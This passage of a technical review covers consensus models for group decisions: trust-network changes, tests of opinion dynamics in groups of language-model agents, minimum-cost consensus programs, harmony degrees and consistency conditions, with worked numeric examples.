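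These models require trust data, which Dong and colleagues describe as difficult to obtain in real life. They also found that few studies used real data, and that the models assumed trust stayed fixed during the group's discussion.

### Choosing the links chooses the outcome

Some models change the network itself to reach agreement. Dong and colleagues call a member an opinion leader if everyone else trusts them directly or through others. If the network has at least one opinion leader and all members give some weight to their own opinions, the group will agree, and the agreed value depends only on the leaders' original opinions. If it has none, an algorithm divides the network into the smallest number of parts that each have a leader, then adds links until the whole group has a leader. With k parts, k − 1 new links are enough, and each must make a leader of one part trust somebody in another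 part.

The network in the example by Förster and colleagues has two parts, so it needs one new link to reach consensus. If member 3 starts to trust member 1, everybody ends up at 8.33. If member 1 starts to trust member 3 instead, everybody ends up at −5. The algorithm treats these solutions as equally good because both use the minimum number of links. The person who chooses between them therefore determines the group's final opinion, even if they care only about reaching agreement.

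Noorazar and colleagues describe a method for adding links between members so that the final opinion falls within a target interval. The 2018 review lists further techniques under the heading of opinion management, including "informed" members who pretend to hold opinions similar to the others' and gradually lead them in a desired direction. A group would probably not accept a decision as its own after learning that the organizers had used this technique.

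Members can also change the trust network themselves. In the model by Förster and colleagues, a randomly chosen member can spend effort in each round to make another member trust them more. In their example, member 1's best move is to raise member 3's trust in member 1 from 0 to 0.72, which connects the group. The member who manipulates always gains influence over the final opinion, and, surprisingly, the manipulated member sometimes does too. Förster and colleagues call such manipulation illegitimate because it controls people against their will. In a book chapter, Dong, Ding and Kou (2024) present "trust relationships improvement" as a way for a feedback mechanism to reach consensus, and then discuss how cliques can manipulate trust to obtain the ranking they want. A feedback mechanism and a clique can make the same change to the network for different reasons.

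The same incentive affects the members' weights. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *An approach to prevent weight manipulation by minimum adjustment and maximum entropy*, observe that low-status members will want equal weights and high-status members will want weights that follow status. They order the weights by the subgroups' size and internal agreement, then look for weights that are as equal as possible and require little change from the members. Members therefore cannot choose the weights themselves, but a faction can still gain weight by appearing united.

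Suggesting a conversation between members who haven't talked is reasonable, but either can persuade the other, so a link in only one direction doesn't represent it well. Suppose members 1 and 3 each give the other a weight of 0.2 and scale down their other weights. The group then agrees on 2.9, which is close to the plain mean of 3.3 and far from both one-sided results. This takes one more link than the minimum. A moderator who wants to change the network should at least calculate the result each possible link would produce and show the group these results before anyone chooses.

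### A test with language-model agents

Testing these models on people is slow and expensive. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested DeGroot's model on groups of AI agents instead. They ran 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds on a network that determined which agents received which messages. The eight topics included Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism and remote work. The researchers used a prompt to assign each agent a starting position (for, neutral or against) and to instruct "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbors. A separate model turned every message into a score, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. The data set covers 764 experiments and more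 than 1.2 million messages.

The groups usually came close to agreement. In the Bitcoin experiments, the standard deviation of the scores (roughly the typical distance from the mean) fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, in a way that fitted exponential decay well. The final standard deviation averaged 0.083 over 315 experiments on all the topics and 0.165 over 108 experiments where the prompts left out the numerical weights, so stating the weights made agreement closer. In about 110 further experiments with different self-weights, the time it took to halve the disagreement was close to that predicted by the formula with the second eigenvalue.

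DeGroot's model predicted the final opinion poorly, with a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the results into for, neutral and against, the model was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

These figures alone don't show that the starting opinions were irrelevant. The researchers drew the 20 starting positions at random, so the weighted average was nearly always close to the middle. If for, neutral and against count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and all members have equal influence, about two thirds of the forecasts would lie between 0.41 and 0.59. Forecasts that varied so little could hardly have matched results that varied more.

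The better evidence comes from 150 experiments in which most agents started on the same side. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favor could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted toward being in favor. The final opinion therefore depended on the topic and on a bias the model probably acquired in training.

A small change to DeGroot's model can explain why the predicted speed of convergence was right but the predicted final opinion was wrong. Suppose that in each round every agent, in addition to averaging, moves 2% of the way toward the same fixed opinion. The agents still converge, and slightly faster, because the pull is the same for all of them. But the group's average also moves toward the fixed opinion by 2% of the remaining distance each round, so after 80 rounds only a fifth of the original distance is left. The pull could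 therefore determine the final opinion even if it was too weak to affect the measured speed.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (June 2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested whether adding a pull toward a shared opinion improves predictions of how a group's opinions change. They ran groups of 30 agents from three families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3) on climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted eight versions of the opinion equations to the results. The added pull cut the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88%, and it helped in all but one of the nine combinations of model and topic. Attachment to the starting opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and extra weight for like-minded neighbors added almost nothing. Probine and colleagues caution that the shared opinion may partly reflect the prompts or the way they scored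 the messages.

They found that equations with no influence between agents often predicted the group about as well as the full model. In the Llama groups, the neighbors' weight never exceeded 0.04. This is a problem for consensus research because agents that each drift toward the same opinion end up in agreement whether or not they affect one another, and a consensus degree can't distinguish this from persuasion.

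DeGroot's model and the Friedkin-Johnsen model also can't describe a group whose opinions move outside their starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves this limit, which arises because both models form each new opinion by averaging earlier ones. If 20 agents all start in favor of Bitcoin and end up against it, no choice of trust weights in either model can reproduce the result.

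Attachment to a first opinion prevents agreement between the two members at 0 and 1, but it can be useful here. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a September 2026 study of such groups, stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model and updated it by a fixed rule. Each language model distorted opinions in its own way when they passed through its messages. In groups that only averaged opinions, the distortion compounded until the agents reached a confident but wrong consensus. Groups whose agents were also pulled back toward their first opinions stayed much closer to the value the theory predicted.

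## The cheapest set of changes that produces agreement

The procedures described so far use a rule to move members' opinions, and that rule determines the total movement. In 2007, Ben-Arieh and Easton instead gave each member a cost per unit moved and looked for the changes that produce agreement at the lowest total cost.

### Full agreement and the weighted median

Suppose the five members of the running example all have to end at the same score p. Each member pays their unit cost times the distance they move, so the total cost is:

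6 × |p − 0| + 3 × |p − 0.09| + 4 × |p − 0.36| + 1 × |p − 0.45| + 2 × |p − 1|

As p rises from 0, member 1 has to move further from their own score, which adds 6 per unit. The other four have less far to move, which saves 3 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 10 per unit, so the total cost falls. Above 0.09, member 2 also has to move further, so each unit adds 9 and saves only 7, and the total rises. The minimum cost is therefore 3.80, at p = 0.09, compared with 4.14 at the weighted mean of 0.26 and 4.34 at member 3's score of 0.36.

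The same reasoning shows that, for any group, the cheapest point for full agreement is the cost-weighted median, where the members below account for at most half of the total cost per unit and so do the members above. A member's distance from this point doesn't affect where it is. If member 5 had scored the option 0.2 instead of 1, the cheapest point would still be 0.09.

Minimum-adjustment models leave out the costs and minimize the total change. *Integrating Consensus-Based Group Decision Making into the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* sets out Dong and colleagues' version, which finds the adjusted preferences closest to the originals that still reach the consensus threshold. This is the minimum-cost model with every member's cost set to 1. In the running example, equal costs move the lowest-cost point from 0.09 to the ordinary median, 0.36. Leaving out the costs therefore assumes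 that all members are equally hard to move.

### Costs that grow with the square of the distance

With a linear cost, the last tenth of a long move costs as much as the first. This is often implausible, since people may readily make a small concession but resist a large one. *Minimum Cost Consensus With Quadratic Cost Functions* (Ben-Arieh, Easton and Evans, 2009) uses costs that grow with the square of the distance, so a move twice as long costs four times as much.

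The point of full agreement with the lowest total cost is then the cost-weighted mean of the members' scores. If kᵢ is member i's unit cost and xᵢ their score, the total cost of agreeing on p is the sum of kᵢ × (p − xᵢ)², which is lowest where the sum of kᵢ × (p − xᵢ) is zero. In the running example this point is 0.26, the same as the collective preference, because each member's weight is their cost divided by 16.

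With quadratic costs, the result depends on how far away the distant members are. If member 5 had scored the option 0.5 instead of 1, the cheapest point would fall from 0.26 to 0.20, while the median, which is cheapest under linear costs, would stay at 0.09. The choice between linear and quadratic costs can therefore change the result as much as the size of each member's cost does. That choice depends on how members experience a concession, which the scores don't measure.

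### Limits on distance and on the average

Groups rarely need full agreement. In the 2007 model, as Labella and colleagues restate it, members only have to come within a distance ε of a common point. In 2011, Zhang, Dong and colleagues required this point to be the collective preference, calculated from the adjusted scores. Labella and colleagues added a limit γ on the average distance, because a limit on each member's distance does not always produce the consensus degree the group wants. With yᵢ for member i's adjusted score and wᵢ for their weight, the full model is:

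- minimize the sum over all members of kᵢ × |yᵢ − xᵢ|
- where c, the collective preference, is the sum of wᵢ × yᵢ
- so that |yᵢ − c| is at most ε for every member
- and the sum of wᵢ × |yᵢ − c| is at most γ

Without the last line, this is the 2011 model. Labella and colleagues also give a version in which γ limits the average distance between pairs of members.

The limit ε controls the outliers, which an average can hide, and γ controls the general spread.

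The absolute values make the model awkward to solve directly, but Rodríguez, Labella and colleagues (2021), in *Comprehensive minimum cost models for large scale group decision making*, turn it into a linear program. This is a problem in which the total and all the conditions are plain weighted sums, and standard software solves such problems with thousands of variables. For each member, they introduce a new variable vᵢ to stand for |yᵢ − xᵢ| and require two things:

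yᵢ − xᵢ ≤ vᵢ and xᵢ − yᵢ ≤ vᵢ

Together these force vᵢ to be at least as large as the distance moved. Because the program minimizes the sum of kᵢ × vᵢ, the two are equal at the optimum. A second variable, zᵢ, is likewise forced to be at least |yᵢ − c|, and the limits become zᵢ ≤ ε and the sum of wᵢ × zᵢ ≤ γ. For the five members, this makes 16 variables and 27 linear conditions.

### The running example

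The table compares the cheapest changes with the retention formula, which moves everybody toward the mean by the same proportion. The retention rate of 0.58 brings the average distance down to exactly 0.15.

| | Start | ε = 0.2 only | ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.15 | Everybody moves in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Member 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Member 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
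| Member 4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Member 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Collective preference | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Average distance to it | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Largest distance to it | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Cost | 0 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.74 |

The cheapest changes cost 11% less than proportional changes with the same average, and they also keep everybody within 0.2 of the collective preference. Proportional changes would have to cost 3.02 to do the same. However, the cheapest changes lower the collective preference from 0.26 to 0.16, while proportional changes leave it at 0.26. The shift is toward members 1 and 2, whose unit costs add up to 9 out of 16.

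The simple rule that only the furthest member moves in each round does surprisingly well here, bringing the average down to 0.15 in eleven rounds at a total cost of 1.58. It does well because unit costs are proportional to weights in this example. As long as members 1 and 2 stay put and the other three only move down, the total cost is 16 times the fall in the collective preference, whichever of the three moves.

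For the same reason, the optimum often isn't unique. With γ at 0.1, Labella and colleagues report two solutions that both have a cost of 2.26. In one, members 3, 4 and 5 end at 0.22, 0.12 and 0.32, and in the other at 0.25, 0.12 and 0.26. In both solutions, member 4 starts above member 3 but ends well below. A moderator couldn't justify this to member 4, because the software happened to return one of many solutions with the same minimum cost.

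### What tighter conditions cost

Labella and colleagues solved the example for a range of limits. These are some of the costs they found, where γ is the limit on the average distance to the collective preference.

| Limit on the average | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| γ = 0.15 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
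| γ = 0.1 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| γ = 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 |

Reducing the largest distance from the collective preference from 0.74 to 0.3 costs 1.01, about a quarter of the cost of full agreement, because only member 5 has to move and member 5 costs little to move. The cost then rises steadily as the limit tightens further, because members 3 and 4 also have to move, and eventually member 1, who costs the most to move.

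In this table, each cost is the larger of the costs of meeting each limit alone, so one of the limits usually adds nothing. Labella and colleagues therefore suggest choosing ε first and solving the model without γ. With ε at 0.2, the solution has an average distance of 0.166, so only a γ below 0.166 requires further changes.

If γ limits the average distance between pairs, the minimum cost for the same numbers is higher. With ε at 0.2 and γ at 0.15, it is 2.14 instead of 1.55. Rodríguez and colleagues state that the version with pairs can never have the lower cost. That is true when all members have the same weight, but their proof uses a step that fails when some weights are large, and the result can then be false. Suppose one member with a weight of 0.3 scores an option 1 and ninety-nine others, who share the remaining 0.7 equally, score it 0. The average distance to the collective preference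 is 0.42, but the average distance between pairs is only 0.31. With γ at 0.35 and no distance limit, the group already meets the condition on pairs but has to change some scores to meet the condition on distance to the collective preference.

### When one limit makes the other redundant

In *Relationship between the distance consensus and the consensus degree* (2022), García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues worked out when a moderator can drop one of the limits. For example, if everybody is within ε of the collective preference, the average distance to it can't be more than ε and the average distance between pairs can't be more than 2ε, so any γ above these values has no effect. Conversely, if the average distance between pairs is at most γ, no member of a group of n can be further than (n − 1) × γ from the collective preference.

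Geometry gives more precise limits. The adjusted scores of five members are a point in five-dimensional space, and all the points that meet a condition form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. One polytope lies inside another exactly when all its corners do, so a program can list the corners of the first and check each one against the second.

If the average distance between pairs is at most 0.1, the simple rule guarantees that every member of the running example is within 0.4 of the collective preference. Checking the corners tightens this bound to 0.32, which is reached when the other four members agree and member 4, who has the smallest weight, differs from them. The limit on pairs is redundant if ε is below about 0.07, so both limits can matter only if ε is between about 0.07 and 0.32. These values depend on the members' weights and not on their preferences, so a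 moderator can calculate them before the meeting.

Dropping a redundant limit also saves time. For 100 simulated members with ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.2, the solver took 480 seconds with the limit on pairs and about half a second without it. The simple rule made this speedup possible. Listing corners is impractical for a group this large, since each absolute value in the average doubles the number of inequalities that describe the polytope.

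### A limit on the largest gap

A group can also limit the largest gap between any two members' scores to δ. In their 2025 work on mutual consensus, García-Zamora and colleagues prove that this needs only one condition per member, so a group of 300 needs 300 conditions instead of the 44,850 needed to cover every pair. The cheapest changes never require two members to swap places, so the program can sort the members by their original scores, keep them in that order and limit only the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

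They also prove that every member who moves ends up at one of the two ends of the new range, because members whose scores are already inside it stay where they are and those outside have no reason to go past the nearest end. The problem is therefore to choose where to put a range of width δ. As with a median, the best position balances the total unit costs of the members below the range and those above it as closely as possible.

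In the running example with δ at 0.15, the cheapest range is 0.09 to 0.24. Moving member 1 up to 0.09 and members 3, 4 and 5 down to 0.24 costs 2.75 in total, and member 2 stays. The table shows the cost of bringing each of the four measures down to 0.15 on its own.

| Measure limited to 0.15 | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Average distance to the collective preference | 1.55 |
| Largest distance to the collective preference | 1.81 |
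| Average distance between pairs | 2.14 |
| Largest gap between two members | 2.75 |

At a threshold of 0.85, reaching agreement costs this group 1.55 or 2.75, depending on the measure. Limiting the largest gap costs 77% more than the weakest limit, but it guarantees that the other three limits are also met.

As δ shrinks, each range can also lie inside the previous one. For example, the ranges for δ of 0.4, 0.15 and 0 are 0 to 0.4, 0.09 to 0.24, and the single point 0.09. When the ranges do this, a moderator who tightens the limit step by step never has to ask anyone to reverse an earlier change.

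### Averages that depend on the order

All the models above calculate the collective preference with a fixed weight for each member. Some groups instead use an ordered weighted average, which sorts the scores and weights them by position, so the highest and lowest scores might count for little, whoever gave them. This makes the cheapest changes much harder to find, because each member's weight depends on the order of the adjusted scores, which the program has yet to choose. The problem is linear for any one order, but ten members have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

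The difficulty also shows in the geometry, because two sets of scores can meet the distance limit when their midpoint doesn't. García-Zamora and colleagues give an example with three members, weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the highest, middle and lowest scores, and a limit of 0.5 on each member's distance from the collective preference. The scores 1, 0.5 and 0 meet the limit, and so do 1, 0 and 0.5. Their midpoint, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, doesn't, because the collective preference falls to 0.4375 and member 1 is 0.5625 away from it. The set of permitted scores is therefore not convex, and standard linear programming doesn't work on such sets.

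The exact method adds yes-or-no variables that record the order. *OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making* (García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports that some random cases with ten members were still unsolved after 180 seconds, while the model with fixed weights took 0.03 seconds. If all members have the same cost and the same weight in the consensus measure, changing the order has no benefit, so the original order can stay and the problem becomes linear again. With that shortcut, problems with 1,000 members took less than 0.1 seconds on average to solve when the program measured distances to the collective preference.

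The work on mutual consensus gives an approximation for unequal costs. It solves the easy model with a limit on the largest gap and adjusts that limit until every member is just within ε of the ordered average. In an example with eight members, the approximation gave a cost of 0.165 almost instantly, while the exact method took 1.4 seconds to find a cost of 0.154.

### Pairwise judgments

When members compare options in pairs, each gives several numbers, and the model minimizes the total cost of changing them. Labella and colleagues solve the three-member example from the earlier sections with unit costs of 2, 5 and 3, ε at 0.3 and γ at 0.2. Almost all the change falls on member 1, who has the lowest unit cost.

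| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, original | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Member 1, adjusted | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Collective preference, original | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Collective preference, adjusted | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The total cost is 2.33. C remains the group's first choice, but the group now prefers B to A instead of A to B. Changes chosen only for their cost can therefore alter the group's ranking, whereas proportional changes never do.

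Member 1's adjusted judgments also contradict one another, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Rodríguez and colleagues address this by requiring each member's judgments and the collective preference to meet a minimum level of consistency. They tested the model on an invented decision in which 190 member states of the United Nations rank four climate policies, with randomly generated judgments and random unit costs from 1 to 5. Without the consistency requirement, the lowest-cost changes cost 123.16 and left 13 states below the minimum consistency of 0.8. With it, all the states met the minimum and the cost rose only to 123.55.

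However, this minimum would not have caught the contradiction in the smaller example. On the measure that Rodríguez and colleagues use, member 1's original judgments have a consistency of 0.81 and the circular ones 0.86. The measure averages the inconsistencies among the judgments, and small inconsistencies in judgments near 0.5 are enough to make preferences circular. A group that wants to rule out circular preferences needs a separate check for them.

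In the same invented decision, limiting the average distance between pairs of members nearly doubled the cost, to 239.37. The model also took longer to solve. With 300 members, the fastest solver took 133 seconds when the model measured distances between pairs, compared with 0.17 seconds when it measured distances to the collective preference.

### Using the optimum as advice

The model calculates one set of final preferences, with no rounds of discussion. A moderator can still use it in rounds by showing each member their adjusted value as a suggestion, letting the group talk, and solving the model again from the revised preferences.

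In the running example, the moderator would first suggest about 0.31 to member 3, 0.36 to members 4 and 5, and no change to members 1 and 2. Suppose members 3 and 4 agree, but member 5 will only come down to 0.6 and makes an argument that persuades member 1 to rise from 0 to 0.2. The moderator then solves the model again and suggests 0.45 to member 5 and no change to anybody else, at a further cost of 0.30. Member 5's target has risen because the argument changed member 1's mind, which a program that kept the original target would not have taken into account.

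García-Zamora and colleagues (2022) prove that, unless the original preferences already meet the conditions, the minimum-cost solution always lies on the boundary of what the conditions permit. The group therefore reaches only the minimum agreement required, and a member who stops slightly short of the suggested value can leave the group below the threshold. A moderator who plans to use the solution as advice should set slightly stricter limits than the group needs.

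### Unknown costs and members nobody asked

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the costs. Rodríguez and colleagues draw them at random in the United Nations example, and Labella and colleagues set them all to 1 when they compare consensus models. It is also unclear what the costs represent. If they are what a moderator spends on persuading or compensating members, adding them up makes sense. If they measure how reluctant members are to give way, adding them up assumes that one person's reluctance is comparable with another's, and members have a reason to overstate it.

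Rodríguez and colleagues list several models that relax the original assumptions. Some use a range instead of a single number for each member's unit cost, some set a limit beyond which members will not compromise, and others give raising and lowering a score different costs. In this last case, if the cost of lowering a score by one unit doubles for each of the five members and the cost of raising it stays the same, the cheapest point for full agreement moves from 0.09 to 0.36.

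These models make the costs more realistic, but most of them need more information about each member than the original did. When a moderator doesn't know the exact costs, ranges are the best option because the moderator can check whether the uncertainty affects the result. In the running example, the cheapest point for full agreement stays at 0.09 for any unit cost of member 1 between 4 and 10, as long as the other costs don't change, so a rough guess is enough. If the result does change within a member's plausible range, the moderator knows to ask about that member's cost.

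The other objection, which applies to all automatic adjustment, is that the program changes members' preferences without consulting them. Researchers who build these models mostly accept this and limit how they use the result. Labella and colleagues, for example, treat the optimum only as a benchmark. In their study of ordered averages, García-Zamora and colleagues count the lack of consultation as an advantage, because it lets them compare ways of weighting members without the influence of a particular feedback mechanism.

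The group can also use the optimum as a benchmark. Before any discussion, the five members could learn that their limits of 0.2 and 0.15 require changes with a cost of at least 1.55, and that member 5 would have to give up most of their initial preference under the minimum-cost solution. They could then decide whether those limits justify that cost before anyone changes a score.

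## How much of each member's own preference survives

If the measure and the weights stay fixed, a group's consensus degree can rise only when at least one member changes their preference, and most members want to change theirs as little as possible. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *A personalized consensus feedback mechanism based on maximum harmony degree*, describe a conflict between the group's aim of reaching consensus and the individual's aim of keeping their original opinion. Every consensus model settles this conflict through its rules for who changes their preference and by how much.

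### Three ways to share the burden

The table shows how far each member of the running example moves in three outcomes. The minimum-cost column limits each member's distance from the collective preference to 0.2 and the average distance to 0.15. The proportional column shows three rounds at a retention rate of 0.8. The last column meets the same limits as the minimum-cost column but minimizes the largest change any member makes. The totals come from unrounded figures.

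| | Minimum cost | Proportional | Smallest largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Member 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Member 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Member 5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Total change | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| Total cost | 1.55 | 2.02 | 4.82 |
| Collective preference at the end | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Average distance to it | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
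| Largest distance to it | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

A group that wants to minimize movement must first decide how to add it up. Proportional adjustment produces less total movement than the minimum-cost solution but costs more, because a unit of movement by member 1 costs three times as much as one by member 5. The minimum-cost solution costs less partly because it assigns five sixths of the movement to a member with a low unit cost.

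Limiting the largest change protects member 5 but places a heavy burden on everyone else. Members 1, 2 and 3 also have to move 0.32, and the total cost exceeds the 3.80 needed for full agreement. The collective preference nearly doubles, although member 5 has only an eighth of the weight. This standard favors people with extreme views, because the others have to move further to meet a member who starts further out.

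If the standard is how close members end up to the collective preference, proportional adjustment fails, because member 5 is still 0.38 away. The other two outcomes leave nobody more than 0.2 away. But this standard ignores where members started, so an outcome can meet it even when one person does nearly all the moving. Proportional adjustment is easier to defend to the members, since each of them moves the same share of the way to the group, 49% here.

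*Consensus modeling with interactive utility and partial preorder of decision-makers* (2023) combines fairness and tolerant behavior in a consensus model and draws on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The coefficient is 0 when everybody bears the same burden and close to 1 when one person in a large group bears all of it. For the changes in the table, it is 0.71 for minimum cost, 0.38 for proportional adjustment and 0.17 for minimizing the largest change. The most equal outcome also involves by far the most total change, so a group should consider both the coefficient and the total.

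### The harmony degree

The harmony degree measures how much of a member's original preference is left after the feedback. Cao and colleagues define it over the judgments that the feedback mechanism picked out for a member to change:

harmony degree = 1 − (sum of |new value − old value| over those judgments) / (number of those judgments)

A member who changes nothing has a harmony degree of 1. To get the group's harmony degree, the researchers average the harmony degrees of the members who had to change something.

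The feedback parameter, δ, is one minus the retention rate. A member moves from x to (1 − δ) × x + δ × t, where t is the mean of the other members' judgments, so the judgment changes by δ × |t − x|. The harmony degree is 1 − δ × D, where D is the member's average distance from t on the judgments in question. It falls linearly as δ rises, and it falls faster for members who start further from t. In the running example, if the collective preference replaces t, a δ of 0.2 gives member 5 a harmony degree of 0.85 and member 3 a harmony degree of 0.98.

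Like an average distance, the group's average harmony degree can hide one member's large change behind other members' small ones. In the minimum-cost solution, member 5's harmony degree is only 0.36, and the group average would also be 0.36 if nobody else had moved. Small changes by members 3 and 4 raise the average to 0.74, even though they add to the total movement.

The harmony degree also describes only a member's own scores, not the decision. In the minimum-cost solution, members 1 and 2 have a harmony degree of 1, and the collective preference also moved closer to both of theirs, from 0.26 to 0.16. In the proportional outcome, member 5's harmony degree is 0.64, but the collective preference didn't move, so member 5 had as much effect on the decision as before.

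### Feedback tailored to each member

Many feedback mechanisms use one fixed parameter for everybody, and their designers often give no reason for the value. Cao and colleagues instead use a program to set a separate parameter for each member below the threshold, maximizing the average harmony degree while bringing every member up to the threshold. A member closer to the group never gets a larger parameter than one further away.

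In the example, experts from five shipping companies assess four ship-breaking plants on debt ratio, size, fixed cost and past operating conditions. Each judgment consists of a degree of trust and a degree of distrust. Expert 4 (0.794) and expert 5 (0.788) are just below the threshold of 0.8, and the mechanism identifies two judgments for expert 4 to change and three for expert 5. The table compares three ways of setting the parameter, and the formula gives each expert's harmony degree.

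| | δ for expert 4 | δ for expert 5 | Harmony, expert 4 | Harmony, expert 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Smallest shared value | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Personalized | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With a parameter of one half, expert 4 would have to raise their trust in one plant's debt ratio from 0.1 to 0.39 and lower their distrust from 0.9 to 0.55. With the personalized value, the formula gives a trust of 0.13 and a distrust of 0.87.

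Most of the improvement comes from not overshooting the consensus threshold. With the shared parameter at one half, the two experts end at 0.833 and 0.821, well above the threshold. A smaller shared parameter raises average harmony from 0.80 to 0.93. Personalizing the parameter adds another 0.03 but leaves expert 5 worse off. Under the shared value, expert 4 changed more and so moved closer to expert 5, which helped expert 5 reach the threshold. When expert 4 changes less, expert 5 has to change more.

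Personalized feedback can never have a lower average harmony degree than the best shared parameter, because the program can also choose equal parameters. Cao and colleagues' proof instead assumes that members with more distant targets get larger parameters. But for the same total, that assumption makes average harmony lower than it would be with a shared parameter. Suppose two members are 0.6 and 0.2 from their targets. With parameters of 0.3 and 0.1, their average harmony degree is 0.90, but with 0.2 for both it is 0.92.

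Cao and colleagues argue that experts will be more willing to accept advice that requires smaller changes to their preferences. That is plausible, but the example doesn't test it because it includes no experts who could accept or refuse the advice.

### When members who already agree also concede

In the ship-breaking example, only the two experts below the threshold change anything. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A bidirectional feedback mechanism for balancing group consensus and individual harmony*, ask when this is reasonable. They use a flexible harmony degree to classify members' behavior as tolerant, rational or in conflict. In the tolerant and rational cases, one round of advice to the discordant members is enough. When a member's own interest conflicts with the group's aim, the researchers argue that members who already agree should make concessions too.

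Suppose member 5 of the running example names the lowest harmony degree they will accept. To bring everybody within 0.2 of the collective preference at the lowest cost, member 5 has to move 0.62, which leaves a harmony degree of 0.38. Member 5 will accept this if their limit is 0.38 or lower. If the limit is 0.5, member 5 stops at a score of 0.5, and the group can't meet its condition unless somebody else moves. For example, if members 1, 2 and 3 each raise their scores by 0.13, the collective preference reaches 0.30 and everybody is within 0.2 of it.

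The 2021 mechanism handles a conflict in two optimization steps. It first looks for concessions between the concordant and discordant members that raise consensus as much as possible. It then looks for changes that bring the discordant members up to the threshold while keeping the harmony degree as high as possible. This order makes sense because the first step narrows the gap that the discordant members have to close in the second.

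Two-sided feedback raises the cost of reaching agreement. In the running example, raising member 5's limit from 0.38 to 0.5 doubles the lowest total cost from 1.32 to 2.64. Member 5's own cost falls from 1.24 to 1.00, while the others' combined cost rises to 1.64. The others bear this added cost to raise member 5's harmony degree, which may be fair if member 5 has strong reasons but is less fair if the limit is a bargaining position.

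Cao, Chiclana and colleagues (2024), in *A bilateral negotiation mechanism by dynamic harmony threshold*, replace a fixed limit with one that can change. This is closer to how people negotiate, since someone who has watched three colleagues give way may be willing to give up more.

In large groups, subgroups usually make concessions to each other. The two-sided model in *Consensus-trust Driven Bidirectional Feedback Mechanism for Improving Consensus* minimizes the changes needed to bring two subgroups into agreement. It also accounts for each subgroup's cohesion, so that the agreement doesn't divide either one.

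An overall harmony degree is of little use at this scale. If 95 members of a group of 100 each move 0.02 and the other five each move 0.6, the average harmony degree is 0.95, although the five have kept only 0.4. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Three-way decision-based consensus feedback mechanism considering conflict level and social network*, therefore control both consensus in the whole group and harmony in each subgroup, and also track the level of conflict. Their method sorts members into supportive, uncertain and non-supportive, and sets the boundaries with a loss function so that the result depends less on prior opinions about the members. Non-supportive members receive feedback first, and each type has its own adjustment rules. In the example above, a rule that starts with the five outlying members would still put most of the burden on them. The subgroup check can detect this,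 but it prevents it only if the group sets a strict enough limit.

### Keeping each member's judgments coherent

A member can also lose the coherence of their preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic consensus models to balance consensus cost, consistency level and consensus degree*, use additive consistency, which requires that for any three options:

A over C = A over B + B over C − 0.5

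The condition contains only sums, so if it holds for two tables of judgments, it also holds for any weighted average of them. If a member's table and the collective table are both consistent, the member's table therefore stays consistent when every judgment in it moves toward the collective one by the same proportion.

Averaging can even reduce contradictions. In an example by Liu and colleagues, representatives of the government, companies, environmental organizations and the public compare four plans for restricting production during severe air pollution. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means no contradiction, the four tables have consistency levels of 0.87, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.57. The plain average of the tables reaches 0.90, higher than any of them, because the members' contradictions point in different directions and partly cancel out. Moving halfway toward this average would raise the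 least consistent member's level from 0.57 to 0.73.

This doesn't carry over to multiplicative consistency, which *Adaptive multi-criteria group decision-making model based on consistency and consensus* (2022) uses. For judgments that sum to 1 in the two directions, it requires:

(A over B) × (B over C) × (C over A) = (A over C) × (C over B) × (B over A)

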